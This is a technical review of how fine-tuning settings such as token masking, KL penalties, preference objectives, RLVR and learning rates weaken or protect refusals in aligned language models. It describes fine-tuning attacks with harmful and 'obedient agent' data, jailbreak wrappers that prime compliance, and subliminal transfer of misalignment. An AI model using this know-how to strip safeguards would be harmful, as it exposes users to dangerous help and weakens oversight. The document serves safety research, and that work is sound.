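Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first answer token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. This warm-up matters because every weight starts at 1, so the first few updates are almost the same as in ordinary training.

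Their main comparison used warm-up in the constrained runs but not in the ordinary ones. A separate experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat tested both kinds of run with and without warm-up. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance on HEx-PHI, which was 1.5% or lower before training.

| Training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
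| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 "obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

With harmful examples, the constraint provided most of the protection and warm-up alone provided none. With the obedience examples, the model needed both. For the three harmless tasks, warm-up alone came within about a percentage point of the full method, so a developer with clean data could have got most of the protection in this experiment without changing the loss. On SAMSum, the constraint without warm-up made almost no difference.

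Results were similar when Gemma-1.1-7B-IT was trained on harmful examples. Its harmful compliance rate was 81.6% after ordinary training and 1.9% after constrained training. But ordinary training on the three harmless tasks raised the rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%, so there was little damage for constrained training to prevent.

The constraint lowered performance slightly on most tasks. For Llama-2, the SAMSum score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, was 51.7 with the ordinary loss and 50.1 with the constrained one. On SQL Create Context, the scores were 99.1 and 98.5. GSM8K accuracy dropped more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, but stayed well above the 25.5% the model scored before training. Gemma's GSM8K accuracy did not fall.

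Qi and colleagues also tried using the same $\beta$ at every position.

| $\beta$ | Harmful compliance after harmful examples | Harmful compliance after SAMSum | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 3.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 3.5% | 34.8% |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Stronger on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 3.2% | 37.4% |

A strong constraint on every token kept the model safe but left it unable to do the math problems. Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens protected the model nearly as well against harmful examples and let it learn the task. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter most when the data are harmful. The SAMSum column is less informative, because even the weakest constraint, which is close to the ordinary loss, gave a low rate when combined with warm-up.

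### Penalties on selected words

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) selected tokens by which words they were, rather than by a fixed rule about the first five positions. They gave harmful questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. They called the 50 tokens whose average probability rose most in the Instruct model "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma.

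Wang and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by changing their scores while the pretrained model was writing. Making all 50 more likely cut harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, compared with 35.0% when random tokens were made more likely. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. So making these tokens more likely is enough to steer a model toward refusal, but most of the pretrained model's safe answers did not depend on them. Because the test used only the pretrained model, it does not show how much an aligned model relies on them.

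The PACT method adds a KL penalty that covers only the safety tokens and gives more weight to the most distinctive ones. The penalty compares the model's predictions with those of a frozen aligned copy at each position in the answer. When a training answer is harmful, however, the frozen copy's input includes the harmful request and the answer so far, so it may also predict more harmful text. PACT therefore mixes in the frozen copy's predictions from the answer alone, without the request.

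Wang and colleagues tested PACT with LoRA on 4,500 task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones, and tested Qi and colleagues' constrained loss on the same data. The table gives harmful compliance on HarmBench. AG News is a set of news stories to sort by topic.

| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
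| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The constrained loss always helped, but far less than it had in the original experiments. With Qwen2.5-7B, it also left GSM8K accuracy at 56.0%, about where it started, while ordinary training raised it to 81.7%. These runs differed from the originals in several ways, including the use of LoRA and batches of 2 examples instead of 64. The results show that the method does not automatically carry over to new models and settings, but they do not show which difference was responsible.

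PACT did better, but only a small part of the improvement came from the choice of tokens. On AG News, harmful compliance was 73.0% with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. Restricting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens lowered this to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from adding the predictions that don't depend on the request.

We can also learn little about benign fine-tuning from PACT's results. When Wang and colleagues removed the harmful examples from the AG News data, ordinary training raised HarmBench compliance only from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT lowered it to 6.0% but reduced task accuracy by 2.3 points.

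### Leaving risky tokens out of the loss

Another approach gives some tokens a weight of zero. The model still reads them as context for later tokens, but it isn't trained to produce them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, began by masking the first five tokens of every answer. This improved safety compared with ordinary fine-tuning but made the model less useful, because the opening of a harmless answer often contains part of what the model needs to learn. They also found shifts toward unsafe behavior at later positions, which this mask would miss.

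Their method, TOSS, trains two extra models, one on harmful data and one on good examples of the task. Each answer token then gets the score

$$S(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{harmful}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A high score means that the harmful model assigns the token a much higher probability than the task model does. TOSS masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens across the whole data set, rather than 10% of each answer, because a harmful answer may contain many risky tokens and a harmless one very few.

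Li and colleagues reported win rates instead of harmful compliance rates. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained in the ordinary way, so 50% means no difference. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on a mixture of 90,000 ordinary and 22,000 harmful examples, TOSS won 87.5% of the HEx-PHI comparisons. SEAL, a method that removes whole examples, won 68.8%. But masking a random 10% of tokens won 65.0%, so a win rate somewhat above 50% is weak evidence of a safer model.

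This matters for the test on data without explicitly harmful content, where TOSS had a win rate of 55.8% and SEAL 55.6%. Even that data set was not typical of a developer's own data, because it included 400 obedience examples and the examples that He and colleagues had selected for the damage they do. TOSS also depends on its harmful reference model. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, training the reference on only 500 harmful examples lowered the win rate to 43.8%, worse than using no mask. Repeatedly retraining the reference on examples with high-scoring tokens corrected this.

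*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that masking can help with harmless data. Its method scores pieces of text instead of tokens. It uses the internal states of three aligned models to find directions typical of safe and unsafe answers, then measures how far each piece of a training answer moves the model toward the unsafe side. Scoring the increase instead of the level keeps one risky phrase from making all the text after it look risky.

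Wu and colleagues masked the riskiest 20% of tokens in Alpaca and Dolly and used LoRA to train four models with 4 to 27 billion weights. Harmful compliance averaged 48.0% after ordinary training and 14.9% with the mask, across both data sets, all four models and two sets of harmful requests. Masking random tokens gave 47.1%, so the protection did not come simply from training on less text.

However, removing the riskiest 20% of whole examples worked just as well, with an average of 15.1%. It also preserved slightly more general usefulness (67.7%, compared with 67.2% for masking). This weakens the case for masking individual tokens when the data are harmless. Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for token masks over removing whole examples, but in data where about a fifth of the examples were harmful.

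A mask made for one model may also fail on another. When Wu and colleagues reused TOSS masks across models, Qwen3-4B trained on Alpaca had a harmful compliance rate of 38.2% on HEx-PHI, compared with 32.1% after ordinary training. This may be because models split text into tokens differently. When the model was trained on Dolly, TOSS masks made for Qwen3-4B lowered the rate from 34.6% to 20.1%.

### A single masked token

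Masking can affect behavior that appears only in a later stage of training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine a model's bad behavior to conversations that contain a particular token. They added this new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model and trained the model on documents in which AI systems behave badly when the token is present and normally otherwise. They later fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, then tested it without the token.

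In the main version, the loss masked every position where the model had to predict the new token. The model could learn what the token implied for the surrounding text but was not trained to write it. A second version used the same data and settings without the mask. Both behaved equally well before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, but afterwards the masked version was "markedly safer", according to the paper. It still gave bad advice on 21% of the test questions about these topics.

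O'Brien and colleagues do not know why the mask helped. The tests also covered deception and power-seeking as well as refusal, and the final training data were openly harmful. Still, changing the weight of one token type, without changing the text, had a large effect on what the model did after later training.

### The weight on request tokens

Because request tokens usually have a weight of zero, the model learns to write answers rather than user messages. Some software gives requests the same weight as answers, and a few services have allowed values in between. OpenAI's older fine-tuning service used 0.01 by default, which OpenAI said could stabilize training when answers are short. The company removed the option in January 2024.

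Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten weights from 0 to 1 on LLaMA 1 7B and LLaMA 2 7B, using three versions of Alpaca and 13 benchmarks. The weight had a statistically significant effect only for the version with short answers, where requests averaged 179 tokens and answers 15. The best weight for that data across all the benchmarks was about 0.24. The gain was less than two percentage points on multiple-choice and short-answer tasks. On tasks that call for long answers, a weight near 1 was best, with a gain of around 20 points.

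The results did not support OpenAI's explanation. Small weights made the training loss less stable but kept the fine-tuned model closer to its starting point in parameter space. Weights above 0.1 moved it much further away.

This setting could plausibly affect refusal. In the short-answer data, the first five answer tokens make up about a third of the total weight when request tokens have zero weight, but less than 3% when every token counts equally. If the software averages the loss over all weighted tokens, a higher request weight reduces the influence of the positions where refusal is most easily weakened. It also trains the model on a large amount of new text, which could also do damage.

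Huerta-Enochian and Ko did not measure refusal, and their models had no safety training, so their results cannot show which effect is larger. Finding out would require fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data with short answers, and changing only the request weight between runs.

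## Penalties, preference terms and sign errors in the loss

Developers can also change the form of the loss by adding a penalty, or by training on comparisons or rewards instead of model answers. A strong KL penalty reduces unwanted changes in behavior, but in one experiment it also lowered task accuracy by 12 percentage points. Whole training methods are harder to compare, because changing the loss often means changing the data too. Apart from one accident with GPT-2, the results below come from open models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights.

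### Six objectives on the same tasks

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six training objectives. The tasks were GSM8K, SuperGPQA engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. Every run used the same LoRA settings and learning rate, and stopped after a fixed number of training tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000.

| Objective | Difference from plain fine-tuning |
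|---|---|
| Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | None |
| KL-regularized | Adds a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 |
| DPO | Compares a preferred answer with a rejected one |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Adds a comparison of this kind to the plain loss, with a weight of 0.05 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Puts a learned marker, such as one for safe text, before the request |
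| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction to behave badly to half of the requests |

Conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting use the standard loss but change the input. The inoculation instruction, like the special token that O'Brien and colleagues added, is meant to confine bad behavior to requests that contain the instruction.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested each model with harmful requests wrapped in five jailbreaks. These included an instruction to start with "Sure, I am happy to help!" and a request to play an unrestricted assistant. After 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, models trained with the six objectives complied with harmful requests at similar rates. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, compliance had risen most steeply under SFT and DPO and was lowest under ORPO. Results from four Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion weights were broadly similar. The researchers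 concluded that the choice of objective has little effect on safety in short runs and a large effect in long ones.

Their own averages only weakly support this conclusion. The table shows the Llama model's harmful compliance, averaged over jailbreaks and training lengths, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 12.3% ± 1.9 | 12.4% ± 1.7 |
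| Inoculation | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 12.4% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 11.2% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 10.9% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.6% ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 10.8% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.5% ± 1.7 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 11.5% ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularized | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 11.0% ± 1.7 | 12.0% ± 1.8 | 11.7% ± 1.7 |

On the three tasks other than GSM8K, all the intervals overlap and no two objectives differ by more than 1.6 points. On GSM8K, the KL-regularized runs had the highest rate and plain SFT the second lowest, although the paper describes the KL penalty as limiting the damage. These rates are averages over training lengths, so they could hide a benefit in long runs only if the KL-regularized runs had a higher rate than SFT in shorter ones.

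ORPO had the lowest average harmful compliance on GSM8K, but this may be partly because Vennemeyer and colleagues trained the ORPO and DPO models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which plain SFT did not receive. A fairer comparison would add the same safe answers to the SFT data, as in replay. The pairs are probably not the whole explanation, since DPO also had them and did no better than SFT. ORPO was also worse at the task, reaching 60.0% accuracy with 8.7% harmful compliance after 800,000 tokens, while inoculation reached 73.5% with 9.3%.

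Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Value Drifts* that the loss itself can matter. They used the same preference data to train with PPO (a standard RLHF algorithm), DPO, and SimPO (which resembles DPO but has no reference model). On questions about climate change, the average probability of a supportive stance rose by 20 points with PPO, 1 point with DPO and 27 points with SimPO. However, the study measured opinions, not refusal.

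### How a KL penalty limits a change

A simplified case shows why the size of the coefficient matters. Suppose the aligned model gives the next token of a training answer a probability of $q = 0.01$, and training can set this probability to any value $p$ without affecting anything else. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the loss at that position is

$$-\log p + \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

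Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of $p$ at which the loss is lowest:

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right] = \frac{1}{p}$$

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Probability after training |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.09 |

*Objective Matters* sets the penalty's coefficient to 0.001, which has almost no effect on the token's final probability. A coefficient of 5 prevents most of the change in that probability, whether the token starts a harmful answer or is the correct answer to a math problem.

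Like Qi and colleagues' constraint on the opening tokens, the penalty has no effect on the first update, when the two models are still identical. Real training is more complicated than this example, because tokens share weights and most runs stop before the loss reaches its minimum.

Coefficients from different studies are not directly comparable, because software may either sum the divergence over tokens or average it. Still, they vary widely. Wang and colleagues used 3 for their penalty on safety tokens, 3,000 times the value in *Objective Matters*.

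### What happens as the penalty gets stronger

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, varied the coefficient while keeping the data fixed. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that never mentions it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a malicious system prompt and had it write sequences of numbers. They used LoRA to train a fresh copy of the model on up to 10,000 of these sequences, without the malicious prompt.

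The trained copy answered eight open-ended questions 20 times each, and a larger Qwen model judged whether the answers were misaligned. The table gives averages over three seeds. Task accuracy is measured on the number sequences.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
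| KL penalty, 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Penalty on the malicious trait only | 6.5% | 99.9% |

Each increase in the coefficient reduced both the misaligned answers and the accuracy. A developer who tested only one coefficient might therefore decide that KL penalties barely work, if it was 0.5, or that they work well but reduce accuracy too much, if it was 5.

The last row shows that this drawback was avoidable. Liu and colleagues wrote a fixed set of questions with malicious and neutral answers, and measured how far training moved the model's probabilities toward the malicious ones. They applied a penalty only when this measure left a narrow band around its starting value, so the model could change freely in other ways. The method requires knowing in advance which trait to watch for, and its results had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across seeds.

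This experiment did not test refusal, because the eight questions were not harmful requests. The training data also came from a deliberately malicious model, so the 29.6% is not an estimate of accidental damage.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested KL penalties on ordinary task data. They updated all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on competition math and, separately, on programming problems. They then tested refusal, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness, bias, attitudes to shutdown and other behaviors.

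| KL coefficient | Average change in test scores | Measurements clearly changed, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 |

These averages ignore the direction of change, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. Plain SFT moved about as many scores in the desired direction as in the wrong one, and the KL penalty pulled both sets back toward the original model's scores. The table therefore shows that the penalty preserved existing behavior, which is an advantage only where that behavior was good.

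### The prompts that the penalty covers

A KL penalty directly limits changes only on the prompts where the software computes it. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, give a bound that makes this precise. They choose a set of reference prompts on which the model should keep its behavior. Let $D$ be the average divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on those prompts. For any category of unwanted output, the average increase in its probability is then at most

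$$\sqrt{D/2}$$

If the reference prompts are harmful requests and the unwanted outputs are harmful answers, a divergence of 0.02 allows harmful compliance to rise by at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a rise of at most 1 point would require a divergence of 0.0002.

A divergence penalty computed on math problems does not guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests. Elcock and colleagues computed their penalty on the training data, so it could protect refusals only indirectly, through weights the model uses for both kinds of prompt. A developer could instead compute the divergence on a separate set of harmful requests, which is similar to replay.

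### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks where a program can check the result, such as math and coding. In the version that Elcock and colleagues used, called GRPO, the model writes 16 answers to each problem. The software scores each answer and calculates its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

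where $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In effect, the advantage serves as the token weight for the whole answer. If all 16 answers get the same score, the reward gives the model nothing to learn from that problem.

Across four models, RLVR changed the average alignment score by 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for plain SFT. But the RLVR runs used half or a quarter of SFT's learning rate and fewer than half as many steps, and each setting had only one run. The training text also differed, since SFT used reference solutions, to which the model may have assigned low probability, and RLVR used the model's own answers. The KL penalty in the RLVR runs, with a coefficient of 0.005, was probably too weak to explain the difference.

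Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to preserve safety. If training fully maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If correct and incorrect answers are equally safe on average, training doesn't change average safety.

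However, the argument treats each prompt separately. It leaves out the fact that prompts share weights, which is why fine-tuning on math weakens refusal. Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit on the change in safety, but it is often too loose to be useful. For example, if the model solves a problem half the time, full optimization would double the probability of every correct answer. The limit would then allow safety to change by 100 percentage points, which is the full possible range.

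In their experiments, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The fall comes from two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose refusals were already weak. Before RLVR, it gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the 1,000 requests from BeaverTails, the largest test set. In the other four RLVR runs, the rate on this set rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points.

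The SFT comparison is also uneven because Cho and colleagues used two public SFT models that other groups had trained on different data. All the models in the next table started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. MATH500 and AIME24 are sets of competition math problems.

| Model | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| RLVR | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
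| SFT, OpenThinker | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| SFT, s1.1 | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

The RLVR model kept more of its refusals, but it also learned much less math. These results do not show whether it would still refuse as often after learning as much as the SFT models did.

### Reversed signs

A single sign error can make training work toward the opposite of its goal. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes such an error. Researchers were using human ratings to train a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights to continue text in a chosen style, such as a positive tone, with a KL penalty meant to keep the writing natural. A code reorganization introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty.

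The model learned to write fluent text with negative sentiment. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

The reward and the penalty can each have the right or wrong sign, which gives four possible goals for training:

| Training maximizes | Expected result |
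|---|---|
| $r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | Fluent text that people rate highly |
| $-r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | Fluent text that people rate poorly |
| $r + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | Incoherent text that the reward model may rate highly |
| $-r + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | Incoherent text that the reward model rates poorly |

If the divergence term has a plus sign, training favors text that the original model would almost never write, most of which is gibberish. If the term keeps its minus sign but the reward is reversed, the formula from Cho and colleagues still applies, with the factor changed to $e^{-r/\beta}$. The most likely outputs are then those with high probability under the original model and low scores from the reward model.

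In OpenAI's explanation, "the reward" probably meant the whole quantity $r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, including the penalty. Flipping its sign gives $-r + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which should produce gibberish, and OpenAI notes that flipping the reward usually does. Flipping the KL term a second time restores its minus sign and gives $-r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which matches what happened. If "the reward" meant only $r$, flipping both signs would give $-r + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the explanation would not fit the table. The two parts can easily end up with different signs because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, programs usually add the reward at the end of an answer but apply the KL penalty at every token.

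The loss formula in *Objective Matters* has a similar error. It subtracts the KL term from a loss that training minimizes, which would reward the model for moving away from the aligned model. This is probably a misprint, because plain SFT significantly changed results on tests for manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic answers, while the KL-regularized runs showed no significant change even after 800,000 tokens. But the KL coefficient was only 0.001, so a sign error in the code could be hard to notice.

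GPT-2 had no trained refusals, but the same mistake is easy to make in safety training. If a developer swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a DPO data set, the loss trains the model to favor harmful answers over refusals. The swap reverses DPO's implicit reward but leaves its built-in KL penalty unchanged, so the harmful answers would probably still be fluent.

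## Learning rate, batch size and length of training

Fine-tuning on the same harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by very different amounts, depending on the training settings. In one study of three small open models, better settings reduced how often the models complied with harmful requests by 63% to 79%. Part of that reduction may have come from the models learning less from the data, and in some other experiments changing the learning rate made little difference. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 14 billion weights.

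### Default and tuned settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimization choices often cause the damage that other researchers attribute to fine-tuning itself. They trained models on harmless data sets, including Dolly and Alpaca, and varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs. The table shows the models' compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench after training on Dolly.

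| Model | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.96% | 4.62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46% | 13.27% |
| Phi-3 | 49.04% | 18.27% |

The training settings clearly matter, but tuning them did not fully prevent the loss of refusals. The tuned Qwen model still answered 69 of the 520 AdvBench requests, and the tuned Phi-3 model answered 95. These counts may understate the loss because AdvBench's requests are blunt.

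The Llama-2 result is less certain than the other two. Results for Dolly in the study by He and colleagues varied by about 8 points across seeds, so chance could explain part of Llama-2's 11-point improvement. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Qwen's 50-point improvement. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the training setup. Anyone who tries many settings and keeps the safest run will tend to pick a lucky one, so they should repeat it with new seeds.

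A more serious problem is that performance on harmless prompts fell in the tuned runs, although the paper's abstract describes it as maintained. A learning rate of zero would preserve every refusal but teach the model nothing, so complying with fewer harmful requests is an improvement only if the model still learns what the developer wanted to teach it.

### Batch size and the number of updates

Batch size is hard to study separately, because it also changes the number of updates. With $N$ examples, $E$ epochs and batches of $B$ examples, the number of updates is about

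$$K = \frac{NE}{B}$$

Dolly has about 15,000 examples. One epoch takes about 1,875 updates with batches of 8, but only 117 with batches of 128. AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so the small-batch run can move the weights sixteen times as far. Its gradients are also noisier, because each comes from fewer examples. If the small-batch run loses more refusals, either difference could be the reason. Fixing the number of updates instead of epochs removes the first difference, but then the large-batch run processes more text.

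Gradient accumulation lets a developer use large batches on a computer with little memory. The software computes gradients for several small batches and adds them up before changing the weights. Four batches of 16 should therefore have the same effect as one batch of 64.

Gradient accumulation may not give the same result as training on one large batch if the software averages the loss within each small batch first. If one small batch has 10 answer tokens and another has 990, giving the two averages equal weight makes each token in the first batch count 99 times as much as a token in the second. This could matter for refusal, since Guan and colleagues found that very short answers do unusual damage. A developer comparing accumulation settings should check how the software averages the loss.

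### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also propose keeping an exponential moving average of the weights during training. After each step, the software combines the previous average with the newest weights:

$$\bar\theta_k = \mu\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + (1-\mu)\,\theta_k$$

The average starts at the aligned model's weights, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old average is kept at each step. With this method, the harmful compliance rate after training on Dolly was 2.70%, measured by keyword matching. Kim and colleagues attribute this result to a more stable training path and to the average retaining the original model's safety properties.

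The second explanation does not fit the formula. With $\mu = 0.25$, the starting weights make up $0.25^{10}$ of the average after ten steps, or less than one part in a million, while the two most recent sets of weights make up 94%. The paper gives different values of $\mu$ in its text and in its ablation (the experiment that varies this setting), so the table shows how much of the starting model would remain under several values. One epoch on Dolly with batches of 64 takes about 234 steps.

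| $\mu$ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 234 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0001% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 79% |

Only values very close to 1 keep a substantial part of the aligned model through a full epoch, and they would also hold back most of what the model had learned about the task.

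The effect of averaging at $\mu = 0.25$ depends on whether training continues from the averaged weights. If the software only records the average, the final average trails the newest weights by about a third of a step, so it should behave almost exactly like the last ordinary checkpoint. A large gain in safety would then be surprising.

If the software puts the average back into the model after every step, the effect is different. Let $u_k$ be the change that the optimizer proposes at step $k$. The new weights are then

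$$\theta_k = \mu\,\theta_{k-1} + (1-\mu)(\theta_{k-1}+u_k) = \theta_{k-1} + (1-\mu)\,u_k$$

This is ordinary training with every step shortened by a quarter. Averaging might still help here, but multiplying the learning rate by 0.75 should give the same improvement. A run with that lower rate and no averaging would be a simple test of this.

### Other evidence on the learning rate

In *DataRx*, a higher learning rate usually weakened refusal more. Differences in learning rate can make one model's refusals look more robust than another's. Qi and colleagues, in their experiments on the opening tokens, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat at $2\times10^{-5}$ and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT at $5\times10^{-6}$. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks barely affected Gemma's refusals, perhaps partly because of its lower learning rate.

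The size of the first few steps may matter more than the combined size of all the steps. Qi and colleagues' ten-step warm-up prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning on SAMSum, though it removed the equivalent of only about five full-sized steps from a run of more than 600.

AdamW's first step could help explain this. The optimizer divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size. The first step has only one gradient to average, so the ratio is close to 1 or −1 for almost every weight. Even weights with tiny gradients then move by nearly the full learning rate, whereas later steps are smaller for weights whose gradients keep changing sign. The warm-up experiment does not test this explanation directly, but it suggests that developers should consider the whole learning-rate schedule, not only the peak rate.

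Other experiments found little or no benefit from lower learning rates. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found limited and fairly uniform harmfulness across five learning rates and five epochs in control runs on harmless data.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models safer by training them to imitate refusals that OpenAI's o1-mini had written for about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. Instead, harmful compliance on a separate multilingual test rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. It also rose slightly for Llama-3-8B, but that change was not statistically significant. No learning rate between $1\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$ produced a net improvement in safety.

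Changing the data worked better. Many of o1-mini's answers discussed the sensitive topic instead of simply refusing. Training on only the simple refusals brought harmful compliance to 12.0% for Gemma, 4.0% for Qwen and 5.9% for Llama, which had started at 12.5%. So better data reversed the damage for two of the three models. This fine-tuning used harmful prompts, so it was not benign, but the results are an exception to the idea that poor settings are usually to blame.

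Data selection also only partly preserves refusals. When Guo and colleagues avoided the Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, the share of harmful requests that one of their models answered after full fine-tuning on 100 examples fell from 83.0% to 54.2%.

The learning rate can also determine whether a defense works. *AsFT* (2025) tested two defenses that add safety data, including the one from Bianchi and colleagues. Both worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful answers increased rapidly outside it. The paper's own method, which penalizes weight changes in directions associated with harmful behavior, worked over a wider range. A developer who finds a good mixture of task data and refusals should therefore test it again after changing the learning rate.

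### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Researchers disagree about whether LoRA protects refusal. The table compares the two methods using Llama results from Guo and colleagues and Gemma results from Zhang, Liu and colleagues.

| Model and training data | Before training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 2.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 44.8% | 71.2% |
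| Gemma-2-2B, o1-mini's refusals | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The Gemma figures are effectively equal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the LoRA training with several seeds and got an average of 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found the opposite order on Llama-3.1-8B, with more damage after LoRA than after full fine-tuning.

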